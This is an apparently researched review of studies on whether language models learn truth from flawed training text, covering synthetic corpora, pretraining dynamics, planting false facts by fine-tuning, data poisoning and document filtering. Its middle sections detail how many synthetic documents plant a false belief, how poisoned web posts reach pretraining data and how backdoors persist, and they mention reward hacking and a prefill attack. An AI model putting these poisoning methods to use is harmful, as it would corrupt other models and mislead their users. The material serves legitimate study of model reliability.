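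The models may not have favoured the false system, even though the correct answer's share was below 50%. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held 65.1% of the probability when compared with the expected error alone. Together, these figures imply that the model gave roughly 43% of the listed probability to the correct answer, 23% to the expected error and 33% to errors that did not fit the pattern. It had apparently learned the pattern only in part, and it may simply have been less sure of the arithmetic. Krestnikov can't separate the two explanations, because the random and predictable corpora contained different problems and the saved results are ratios of probabilities.

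The shares in the top row are also ratios. A model that gives 50% of its probability to the correct answer, 40% to listed errors and 10% to strings that the generator could never produce would score 56% without preferring the truth. Models trained only on correct answers scored above 96%, which shows that they placed little probability on the listed errors but doesn't show how models behave after training on contradictions.

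In the table, the largest model has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest, yet it scores almost the same against random errors. These figures give no reason to expect that a larger model of the same kind would learn to reject a consistent false rule.

### The same test on Wikipedia text

Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names, dates and other specific items. In the consistent version, the same substitution applied throughout, so every mention of Paris might become Oslo. Even on real prose, models with up to 86 million parameters preferred the original paragraph in only 45.9–48.7% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

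With random substitutions, models gave the original paragraph a higher probability than the altered one in about 70% of comparisons. That figure is uninformative because the typical paragraph had eight replaced items, each with many possible substitutes. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would have given the original the higher probability nearly every time. Krestnikov tried to solve this by using paragraphs with a single replaced item and adding up the probabilities of all possible substitutes, about 2,800 per paragraph. Even an 86-million-parameter model trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct item only 5.6% of the total probability. Measuring the correct item's share works for mathematics because a program can list the possible errors, but most claims on the web have no comparable list.

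### Learning which sources agree

Krestnikov's corpora did not identify the author of a solution. On the web, a reader can often tell a health agency from a conspiracy site, and an earlier paper, *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), based its account of truthfulness on that difference. It proposed that models group authors who share features such as style and agreement on certain facts, and that a group of mostly truthful authors forms a "persona". Under this account, once a model infers from a question or passage that this persona fits, it continues as the persona would, even on topics where it has never seen a particular author write. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* later gave a related account based on the fact that true statements tend to appear together.

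To test the idea, the researchers trained a four-layer transformer on equations written by invented authors. Every operator had two meanings, one labelled true and one false, so a symbol could mean addition for some authors and subtraction for others. Each equation began with its author's name as a source label. Three authors used all four operators. Four others used only three in training, so the researchers could test the model on the fourth.

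In one corpus, two of the first three authors nearly always used the true meanings and the third nearly always used the false ones. When a new author had been consistently truthful or untruthful on three operators, the model extended that pattern to the fourth. In the second corpus, each of the first three authors was truthful on a different pair of operators. The model then mostly produced false answers on the fourth operator for a new author who had been truthful on the other three, because the most similar earlier author had been wrong about it.

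A source's good record on some subjects helps a model judge it on others only if reliability tends to carry over between subjects in the corpus. The experiment does not show how a model would discover which group is right, because Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning to call true.

The network also computed both the true and the false answer before giving one. Simple classifiers could recover each answer from its activations with 79–100% accuracy, whoever the author was, compared with 24–48% for the result of an unrelated operation. If large models work the same way, post-training can make them more truthful by changing which answer they give, without teaching them any new facts.

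An experiment with Alpaca, an early chat model, fits that explanation. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned it on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions, and the share of the other questions it answered truthfully rose from 39.0% to 74.4%, according to an automated judge. Human graders found a smaller rise, from 31.7% to 58.0%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions did not help. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so Alpaca may partly have learned to reject the premise. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, truthfulness rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered the score to 30.7%, so teaching the model to answer falsely was apparently easier.

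### What sounds true during pretraining

Small artificial corpora can't show whether a preference for truth develops steadily in a model that reads trillions of tokens. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined this question in two families of open models, OLMo3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion. The developers of both had published checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

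One of their tests checks whether a model labels claims by whether they are true or by whether they sound true. The prompt begins with correctly labeled claims that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labeled "False". The model then has to label a claim that sounds wrong but is true, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", or a common misconception, such as "Frogs are reptiles". Both rules fit the examples equally well, so only the model's label for the final claim shows which one it applies.

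In both families, performance repeatedly rose and fell between neighbouring checkpoints, even after trillions of tokens. In a related test from the same study, the answers to a series of sums happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the last sum breaks the pattern. OLMo3-32B got 81% of these problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets, including general knowledge questions, stayed stable over the same checkpoints. The swings also appeared in the models' probabilities, so scoring answers as simply right or wrong did not cause them. A single further training step barely changed the results, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. The researchers suspect, but haven't shown directly, that shallow and more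 general ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which one the model uses.

The stable scores on ordinary questions make it unlikely that a model forgot many facts and then relearned them. More probably, it kept the facts but changed how it interpreted the truth test. The failure would then be in the model's answers, which post-training might correct, and not necessarily in what it learned from the corpus.

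Larger models resisted misleading patterns more often, and their results on different datasets were more strongly correlated. But they had the same swings on harder tasks, and they had no advantage over smaller models when compared at equal computation instead of equal numbers of tokens.

The tests may still help developers choose a better checkpoint. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint of OLMo3-32B that did well across their tests, from 4.5 trillion tokens into training, and one that did badly, from 4.9 trillion. After identical training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final one. After general post-training, it was more robust to an attack in which someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue, scoring 53%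 against 21%.

They also used the swings to choose training text. For the test with consecutive answers, they selected text that had accompanied improvement in the original run and continued training OLMo3-32B on it. The model then kept solving the sums, while training on text chosen for the opposite effect made it keep following the pattern. No one has reported the same experiment for the truth test. If it worked there, developers could strengthen a preference for truth without labeling individual statements as true or false.

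In a May 2026 blog version of the work, Wen and colleagues were optimistic that a well-pretrained model would generalise from imperfect supervision in a "truth-seeking way". They doubted that simpler solutions generalise better. Checkpoints that did well could have simple or complex internal activity, and measures of complexity predicted success little better than a random baseline. Simple internal activity is not the same as a short description, but the result is another reason to doubt that compression alone will lead models to the truth.

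### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Whether a model seems to know a fact also depends on how someone asks. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied the gap between recognising a correct answer and producing it. They fine-tuned eight existing models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts rather than training models from scratch. One fact was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Because the names were new, the researchers knew exactly how much text about each fact the models had seen.

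The training text consisted of ten paraphrases of each fact and contained no questions. After each pass through it, the researchers asked the model to name the cure, to confirm the right one and to reject a wrong one. All eight models learned to judge answers while they could still hardly ever produce them. In most of them this gap closed with further training, but in the smaller Phi-4 model it never did. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the gap.

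Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Recall of the invented facts fell sharply, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off, with a higher plateau in the larger models. A model can therefore seem to have lost a fact that it still recognises.

In the experiment most relevant to mixed corpora, the researchers changed the facts by replacing the old answer with a new one in every training sentence, then continued training. The models now gave the new answer when asked for it, but when asked to check a proposed answer, they accepted both the new one and the old one. A test limited to questions about the current answer would miss this failure. The new text never stated that the old answer was wrong, and real updates often leave that out too. For example, an article about a new prime minister may never mention the previous one.

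The researchers looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking about stock index levels, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They expected the web to contain the most about stock index levels and the least about lottery numbers. GPT-5.4 recalled 45% of the facts and judged 73% of proposed answers correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled 65% and judged 83% correctly.

These averages exaggerate the gap, because guessing yields 50% on recognition and almost nothing on recall. A model that knew 45% of the facts and guessed about the rest would judge 72.5% correctly, and one that knew 65% would judge 82.5% correctly, which is almost exactly what the two models scored. The evidence of a gap is better for particular periods. GPT-5.4 recalled half of the scores of basketball games from around 2013, so the same reasoning predicts 75% on recognition, but it averaged 84%,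 confirming 80% of correct scores and rejecting 88% of false ones.

More reasoning before answering did not improve recall. It made GPT-5.4 more likely to accept any proposed answer. The model confirmed 90% of correct answers, up from 82%, but rejected only 61% of false ones, down from 64%. When asked which song held a given place in the Billboard charts in a given week, models were also worse at rejecting the song that had held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

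More text about a fact seems to help with both recognition and recall, and Davidson and colleagues do not consider the gap between the two a permanent limit of the technology. But their controlled results come from fine-tuning on short, clean sentences, and no one has repeated them in full pretraining. The training text also gave only one answer at a time for each fact. More text would not necessarily help a model choose between two answers that keep appearing side by side.

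### From small models to frontier training

Krestnikov's results refute the claim that predicting text always leads a model towards the truth, because they include several clear counterexamples in mathematics and in altered Wikipedia text. It is much less certain that models trained on a large part of the web would fail in the same way.

Artificial corpora leave out much of what could expose a falsehood. Krestnikov found some sign of this in problems where the consequences of a consistent false rule could be checked using another area of mathematics. The smallest models preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of comparisons on these problems, compared with 47.2% otherwise, and the 86-million-parameter models did so in 60.5%, compared with 51.4%. The size of the effect is doubtful because the experiment used only pairwise comparisons. But the result supports the expectation that a false claim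 is harder to sustain when text on related subjects conflicts with it.

Real corpora are also harder because common misconceptions are not random, and some appear more often than their corrections. In Krestnikov's smallest models, a consistent false system that supplied 60% of the solutions won 72% of comparisons, and one that supplied 80% won 90%. An author's politics, profession or commercial interests also predict many real errors, much as one digit predicted the errors in the multiplication problems.

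The results from small models can't be extrapolated to a date. Between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, the preference for truth over random errors stayed flat, but all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may not have had enough training to show an advantage. Network design also mattered. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters scored 51.2% against random errors, compared with 56.8% for a more modern design of almost the same size, a difference about as large as the preference itself.

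A better experiment would use the same problems in every corpus, record absolute probabilities and give larger models proportionately more training. It would also vary how much independent evidence contradicts the false system, since that is probably the main difference between these corpora and the web. The existing experiments needed little computing time. Krestnikov's most recent set of 81 runs, which included models with billions of parameters, took about 45 hours on a single processor.

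## Experiments that plant false facts in trained models

Krestnikov's models had no prior knowledge to help them choose between right and wrong solutions. A finished model has already learned from much of the web and can usually state that most cakes bake at about 350°F. To test how well this knowledge protects a model, researchers continue training it on documents stating that the right temperature is 450°F. They then measure its belief rate, give it tasks in which the temperature matters, and try to argue it out of the claim.

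Many of these researchers want the planting to succeed. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, want to make a model treat a safety test as real use, to see how it behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test. Methods developed for this purpose are more effective at planting false facts than accidental errors would be, so the results are closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary web noise.

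### Measuring how deep a planted fact goes

The most detailed experiments are in *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta. For each fact, they described a world in which it was true, including supporting evidence and consequences. Other language models turned the description into about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, papers and other documents, averaging 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages, without selecting for pages that contradicted the claim.

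They sorted the facts by how much a model's existing knowledge conflicts with them.

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training corpus |
| Events before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event, but no basic knowledge |
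| Subtle falsehoods | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which a planted fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining, and they measure it in three ways. *Generality* is whether the model uses the fact when the prompt doesn't mention it. After planting the cake temperature, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. *Robustness* is whether the fact survives scrutiny and argument. The third measure is whether the model's *internal representations* of the fact resemble those of true statements.

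The planted facts passed most of the tests of generality. The model consistently used all but the egregious ones in practical tasks, and it also carried them into reasoning about questions several steps removed from the facts themselves. For example, the false law of gravity affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The model also answered in line with the planted facts in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the planted documents were in English.

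To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered the belief rate only slightly. When they asked the model to find the errors in a text repeating the planted claim, it usually missed the claim unless the claim was one of the least plausible. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim over four turns. The fine-tuned model often argued back, citing invented details from its training documents.

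Telling a model to accept a false fact had a shallower effect than training it on varied documents. Slocum and colleagues wrote 20 persuasive instructions for each fact and used the best one. The instructed model applied the fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Directly editing the weights associated with a fact mostly failed even on related tasks.

Models trained on egregious facts behaved inconsistently. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model can therefore meet the first partial goal, recognising a false statement when asked, while still using that statement to solve problems.

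In Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning had almost no effect on the belief rate for six planted facts, even with instructions to look for contradictions. The model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it tended to move towards the truth on egregious facts and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training has so far given models little practice in questioning what they have learned, and that future training might give them more.

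The internal evidence is more mixed. Standard truth probes classified most planted facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false. But the probes did the same when the model had only been instructed to accept the fact, so passing this test does not show that a belief is deep. In a stricter test, researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell false from true, leaving out one subject at a time for testing. These probes caught most of the false facts but missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

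Even a successful probe may have detected something other than falsity. The planted documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and one probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was. The results for events after the cutoff also need caution. The real events were often surprising, like the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the original model already tended to favour the false versions, in which nothing had happened.

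Across all 24 facts, the best predictor of success was the probability the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question, which explained nearly 60% of the variation on most measures. Existing knowledge does protect a model, but mainly against claims to which it already gives a very low probability, and a well-made planted falsehood would not be one of them.

### Documents that announce their own falsity

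In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues tested whether a warning in the training text would stop a model from absorbing the false claims. They began every planted document with a notice saying the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also summarised the false account and pointed out which parts were wrong.

When the researchers asked the model whether these documents were trustworthy, it easily found the notice and recognised that they were false. Yet when the model was trained on the documents, the notices lowered the belief rate for egregious facts but had little or no effect for the other classes. A more conspicuous notice, "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan", did no better.

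The way training works may explain this result, though the experiment did not test this. A notice doesn't change which token comes next, so if the document gives 450°F, the model still reduces its loss by predicting 450. Unlike in the bridge example, the researchers added no unmarked documents that gave the true version, so a model that applied the falsehood everywhere would have had almost the same loss as one that confined it to marked documents. Notices may work better on the web, where debunked claims and correct accounts appear side by side.

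One change prevented the planting. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction in which they said that the facts were false and that the model should pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model did not believe the planted facts, however plausible they were. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents only partly worked. Slocum and colleagues think that training on the conversations changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Their explanation resembles the "persona" account of Joshi and colleagues, and may also help explain how models can learn from novels without taking the plots for fact.

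The researchers first trained a copy of the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about how false facts are planted, but this did not lower the rate at which it later believed the planted facts. The original Llama model also rated the planted documents on most subjects as highly artificial, but still learned from them. These results suggest that a model's ability to judge a document when asked has little influence on how much it learns from that document. The better judgement that newer models show in conversation would not by itself make them learn selectively.

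### How much false text it takes

Slocum and colleagues also varied the amount of text. Planting 500 documents had a small effect. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, belief rates on direct questions were high for subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff, while belief in egregious falsehoods kept rising with more text. For the more plausible facts, repeating a small set of documents worked about as well as using many different ones. For one egregious falsehood, training on 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 for the same number of steps cut belief on open questions from 80% to 50%.

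With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of a single description were enough to change the model's direct answers, but the model used the planted fact much more in indirect reasoning when the documents came from many different prompts. This makes copied text less dangerous than its volume suggests, and a rumour that people retell in many settings more dangerous.

The apparent reliability of the sources hardly mattered. The researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and found no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered the model's belief in the claim on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Documents instilled belief most effectively when they agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. Other researchers have found signs of "implicit meta-learning",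 in which a model learns to rely more on sources that have proved reliable. In this experiment, however, any reputation a famous institution had gained during pretraining did not noticeably affect what the model learned from documents citing it.

These corpora contained no deliberate contradictions. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, instead mixed true and false statements of the same facts in different proportions. They used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 52 well-established facts. In one example, the false text called a hockey puck a ball.

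When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. Another 25–35% of answers typically matched neither version. Excluding those, about a tenth of answers were false when a tenth of the text was false, and between a third and a half were false when half the text was. The models' answers therefore fairly closely matched the proportions in their new training text, as the calculation in the bridge example predicts. Having learned the right answers in pretraining helped them modestly at most.

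Models often kept preferring the right answer over many checkpoints and then suddenly switched. Concrete, frequently mentioned facts shifted more than specialised ones, despite the finding that egregious falsehoods are hard to plant. The difference may be that swapping one short answer for another, such as "puck" for "ball", requires little else to change, while an inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with much of physics.

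Sutradhar and Roger also varied the number of documents per fact, but they measured how readily a model accepts new claims in a format it has been trained to follow, not how much text it takes to plant a fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts, placing a tag that stated the fact before each document. They then put 80 different false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as its source. The model did so in 8% of answers before this training, 21% after training on one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

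The number of different training facts had a larger effect. On simple questions, belief in new facts placed in the tag rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model had learned to treat anything in the tag as its own knowledge.

### When a correct answer hides an error

A belief rate based on direct questions can overstate the effect of false training as well as understate it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on statements that gave countries the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They then had the models play a game in which a simple program asked seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was one of four named cities. The program used the answers to pick one of eight cities. Its rule for picking allowed for one wrong answer and never changed, so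 any change in its picks came from the model.

After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons. In the game, though, they picked the false capital only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true statements. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the false capital in 99.4% of direct comparisons, but its answers led to the true capital in 88.4% of games. The short, repetitive statements may explain part of this gap, since Slocum and colleagues found that variety makes a planted fact spread.

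The smallest model also sometimes switched to the false capital in games even when it still preferred the true one. After a smaller dose of false training, it still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its pick moved from the true capital to the false one. In those cases, the training had weakened the preference for the truth without reversing it, and a test that recorded only the preferred answer did not detect the change.

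Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair the damage. After further training on text that left out the affected countries, the number of prompts on which the model began its answer with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements restored the direct answers, but not always the decisions that depended on them.

The clearest case comes from three runs of one model, trained on false statements in place of the true ones. After correction, the model preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model given the same correction without the earlier false training scored 88.4% in the game.

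In 696 of the corrected model's 825 games, it passed every direct test and the program still picked a wrong city. Only 25 games ended with the planted capital, so the errors don't show that the model still held the false belief. It answered "true" about half the time, whatever the right answer was. Training had apparently damaged its ability to use the fact in this kind of question.

The result also depended on the setup. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they usually do on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%, and previously misled models did better than the others in some runs and worse in others. With Llama and Gemma models, the correction harmed performance in the game even without earlier training on false statements. Correcting an answer can therefore leave lasting damage, but these experiments do not show how often it does.

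During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on text in which such posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. Afterwards, 15 of the model's 36 summaries and briefings stated arson arrests as fact, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts.

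Only seven of those 15 false answers gave the figure of 183, so a developer who checked only for that number would have missed the other eight. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Text about "arrests for arson" taught the false claim even when it gave the correct number, 24, while text about charges never did.

### Effects on the rest of the model

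Training on a falsehood might also weaken a model's general distinction between true and false statements. A blog post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, tested this on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using truth probes and 40 simple statements such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". In the original 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave true statements an average score of 0.90 and false ones 0.02, a difference of 0.88. The difference fell to 0.78 after training on a false account about baking, 0.73 after one about a new dwarf planet, and 0.67 after one about mathematics. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79.

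The controls make the cause less certain. Training the larger model on travel-booking dialogues or ordinary assistant conversations left the difference at 0.88 and 0.89, respectively. But training on mathematics problems, which asserted no false account, reduced it to 0.75, about as much as the false documents did. A narrow change of subject may therefore be enough to cause the drop. No control used synthetic documents about one *true* claim, which would have been the best comparison.

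Other measurements also showed side effects. Sutradhar and Roger report that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real places and people from invented ones, although their scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. Churina and colleagues found that commonsense reasoning deteriorated much more after training on false text than after continued training without it. Scores on TruthfulQA and a second alignment test remained mostly stable, so a developer would not have detected the planted facts from either test.

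Heavy training on one subject makes models bring it up when asked about other subjects. A model trained on false claims about a drug for the disease ALS mentioned it in answers about healthcare careers. Slocum and colleagues reduced this tendency, partly by adding ordinary web text, but did not eliminate it.

Planted beliefs also have limits as a way to change behaviour. *Reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the task, can lead to wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent that spread by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. The attempt failed, even though the method was close to that of Slocum and colleagues. A model can evidently absorb a claim well enough to repeat it without the claim shaping what it learns later.

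### How far these results apply to pretraining

The main objection to this evidence is that fine-tuning on one falsehood is very different from pretraining on the web. In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, half of the documents promoted a single claim, and the model saw them after it had already learned the truth. In pretraining, 20 million tokens about one claim would make up only about three millionths of the 5.9 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3, and millions of other documents might conflict with them.

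Some results support the objection. In *Layer of Truth*, models rarely gave false answers when 90% of the text was true, even though the corpus contained only statements of the tested facts. With heavier training on false statements, the models' explanations eventually broke down into loops and fragments, which suggests that the narrow training caused general damage as well as a change in belief. Wen and colleagues also suspect that recent text influences a model more than earlier text. If so, a falsehood that comes last in training would have a stronger effect than one spread through the corpus.

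Studies of deliberate poisoning show that even a small share of planted documents can do harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of planted documents needed stayed nearly the same across these models, so their share of the corpus fell by a factor of about forty. An attacker therefore does not have to plant proportionally more documents as training corpora grow.

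But those documents planted backdoors, which are hidden reactions to a trigger in the prompt. A rare trigger appears in almost no other text, however large the corpus, whereas a false claim about a well-known subject competes with text stating the true one. More clean text could therefore dilute a false claim without weakening a backdoor. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) is more relevant here. It planted biased comparisons between products and between facts during pretraining, and the models still favoured the planted side after post-training, without a trigger. This result and the medical experiment by Alber and colleagues show that planted claims can take hold without concentrated fine-tuning.

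A false document also has to enter the corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public discussion areas on websites as places to plant text, and developed a method to estimate how much of it remains after web crawling and data cleaning. They concluded that such attacks are feasible at web scale, but that researchers need to measure how much planted text gets through instead of assuming all of it does.

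The objection is therefore strongest for subjects with abundant independent evidence, such as gravity or the capital of France, and weaker for recent events, obscure people and new products. Planting false facts also worked best with plausible claims about recent events. Developers create similar conditions when they update a model with new text, because that text comes late in training and often concerns events that the earlier training data doesn't cover.

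Among open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones absorbed six planted facts at least as well as the smaller ones. Planting also worked very well in GPT-4.1, the most capable model that Slocum and colleagues tested. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer training methods may have changed the trend. Researchers could test directly how much contrary evidence a model needs to reject a false claim, and whether that amount falls as models improve. They would scatter the same false documents through several complete pretraining runs, vary the amount of true text on the same subject, and then apply the full set of belief-depth measures.

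## Experiments with filtering and source labels

In the planting experiments, every false document reached the model. Developers normally discard most of the web text they collect before pretraining, and they can label the rest by source. Either step could, in principle, stop a model from learning a falsehood. However, most experiments with filters and labels measured how efficiently a model learns, and few checked whether what it learns is true.

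### How a filter decides what to keep

A document filter scores each document and discards those on the wrong side of a threshold. Many scores are simple counts. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied several common filters to a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Requiring at least two common English words such as "the" or "with" left 50.4% of the text. A limit on repeated lines and phrases left 45.3%, and an English-language classifier left 28.2%. Combining these filters with similar ones left 13%, which approximates the public dataset RefinedWeb. Removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier reduced that to 2.1%.

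According to Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the quality classifier used to build the FineWeb-Edu corpus learned from 450,000 web samples that a Llama 3 model had rated from 0 to 5 for educational value. A page can explain a mistaken theory clearly, so a high rating does not mean that the page is accurate. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

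Whether a filter helps with a particular fact depends on which documents it removes. Mohri and colleagues work this out for a simplified model that gives each answer in proportion to its share of the relevant training examples. Let *P* be the share of those examples that give the right answer. Let *r* be the fraction of wrong examples that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right ones that it keeps. After filtering, the share of the right answer is

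*P*′ = *P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*r*),

which is higher than *P* only if *r* is below 1. In the bridge example, if 1912 is the right year, *P* is 10/13, or 0.77. A filter that keeps nine of the ten right documents and one of the three wrong ones raises the share to 0.90. But suppose the careless travel site is well written, and the filter keeps all three of its pages and only five of the other ten. The share then falls to 0.63.

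### Removing a subject token by token

Filtering out whole documents discards useful sentences along with unwanted ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tested this method by trying to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

Rathi and Radford got labelled examples using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features. Claude models described the features and picked out those related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of the 600 selected features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". This method took too much compute to run on an entire corpus,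 so they trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier reads text in both directions, since only the surrounding words show whether "virus" refers to medicine or to computing. It agrees with the original labels on 89% of tokens.

Researchers used a classifier to filter medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the most effective version, they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder and left them out of the loss. The largest model then predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents was less effective, equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of about 30. Both methods became more effective as models grew. On two medical exams, the 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data scored near chance, while their scores in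 subjects unrelated to medicine hardly changed.

This result shows that a developer can remove a subject from the training data, which is easier than removing falsehoods. Medical text has its own vocabulary, so a classifier can find it without any information about which claims are right. But a false sentence about a drug uses much the same words as a true one.

Removing a subject from the training data can make a model's answers about it less accurate. When Rathi and Radford asked the filtered models common health questions, a judge model rated the answers far less correct than those of an unfiltered model. Some were fluent but false, such as one that linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. The filtered models' activations could still be used to separate medical tokens from others, but worked poorly for separating neurology from infectious disease. A model that has never learned a subject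 will presumably also struggle to distinguish true claims about it from false ones.

When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by setting the threshold to remove more text of every kind, then training a larger model on the rest. A developer who did this with a falsehood filter would discard many true statements, and a classifier for falsehood would probably make more errors than one for medicine.

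### Whether large models need filters at all

A strict filter may leave so little text that a long training run has to repeat it many times. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), an early study of models trained on images and text, found that a filter keeping about a tenth of the data helped when computation was scarce. With more computation, training used each remaining example around 32 times, and the advantage of filtering disappeared.

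Mohri and colleagues looked for the same reversal in language models. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of several sizes on each version for increasing lengths of time. They measured the loss on three cleaner collections of text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached the lowest loss when trained on the unfiltered text.

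They also added junk to the sample. Strings of random letters did little harm to large models, and web pages with scrambled word order even helped. A 330-million-parameter model trained for long enough on two scrambled tokens for every ordinary one had a lower loss than one trained without the junk, perhaps because scrambled pages still show which words occur together.

To explain why junk does so little harm, the researchers analysed a simple network that learns several tasks at once. If the network has enough capacity, it can learn every task without disturbing the others, and junk is just another task. But this works only if the input shows which task applies. A model can recognise scrambled text only after seeing a few words of it, and the benefit of adding scrambled pages disappeared when the model was predicting the first token of a document.

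A false statement in ordinary prose poses the same difficulty, because the words before it may not indicate that it is false. Mohri and colleagues therefore expect that enough copies of a sentence such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would teach a model the wrong capital, but they argue that such text is rare. They searched Common Crawl by keyword for pages related to questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, and had GPT-5 mini judge each page.

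| Subject | Average pages supporting the right answer | Average pages refuting it |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

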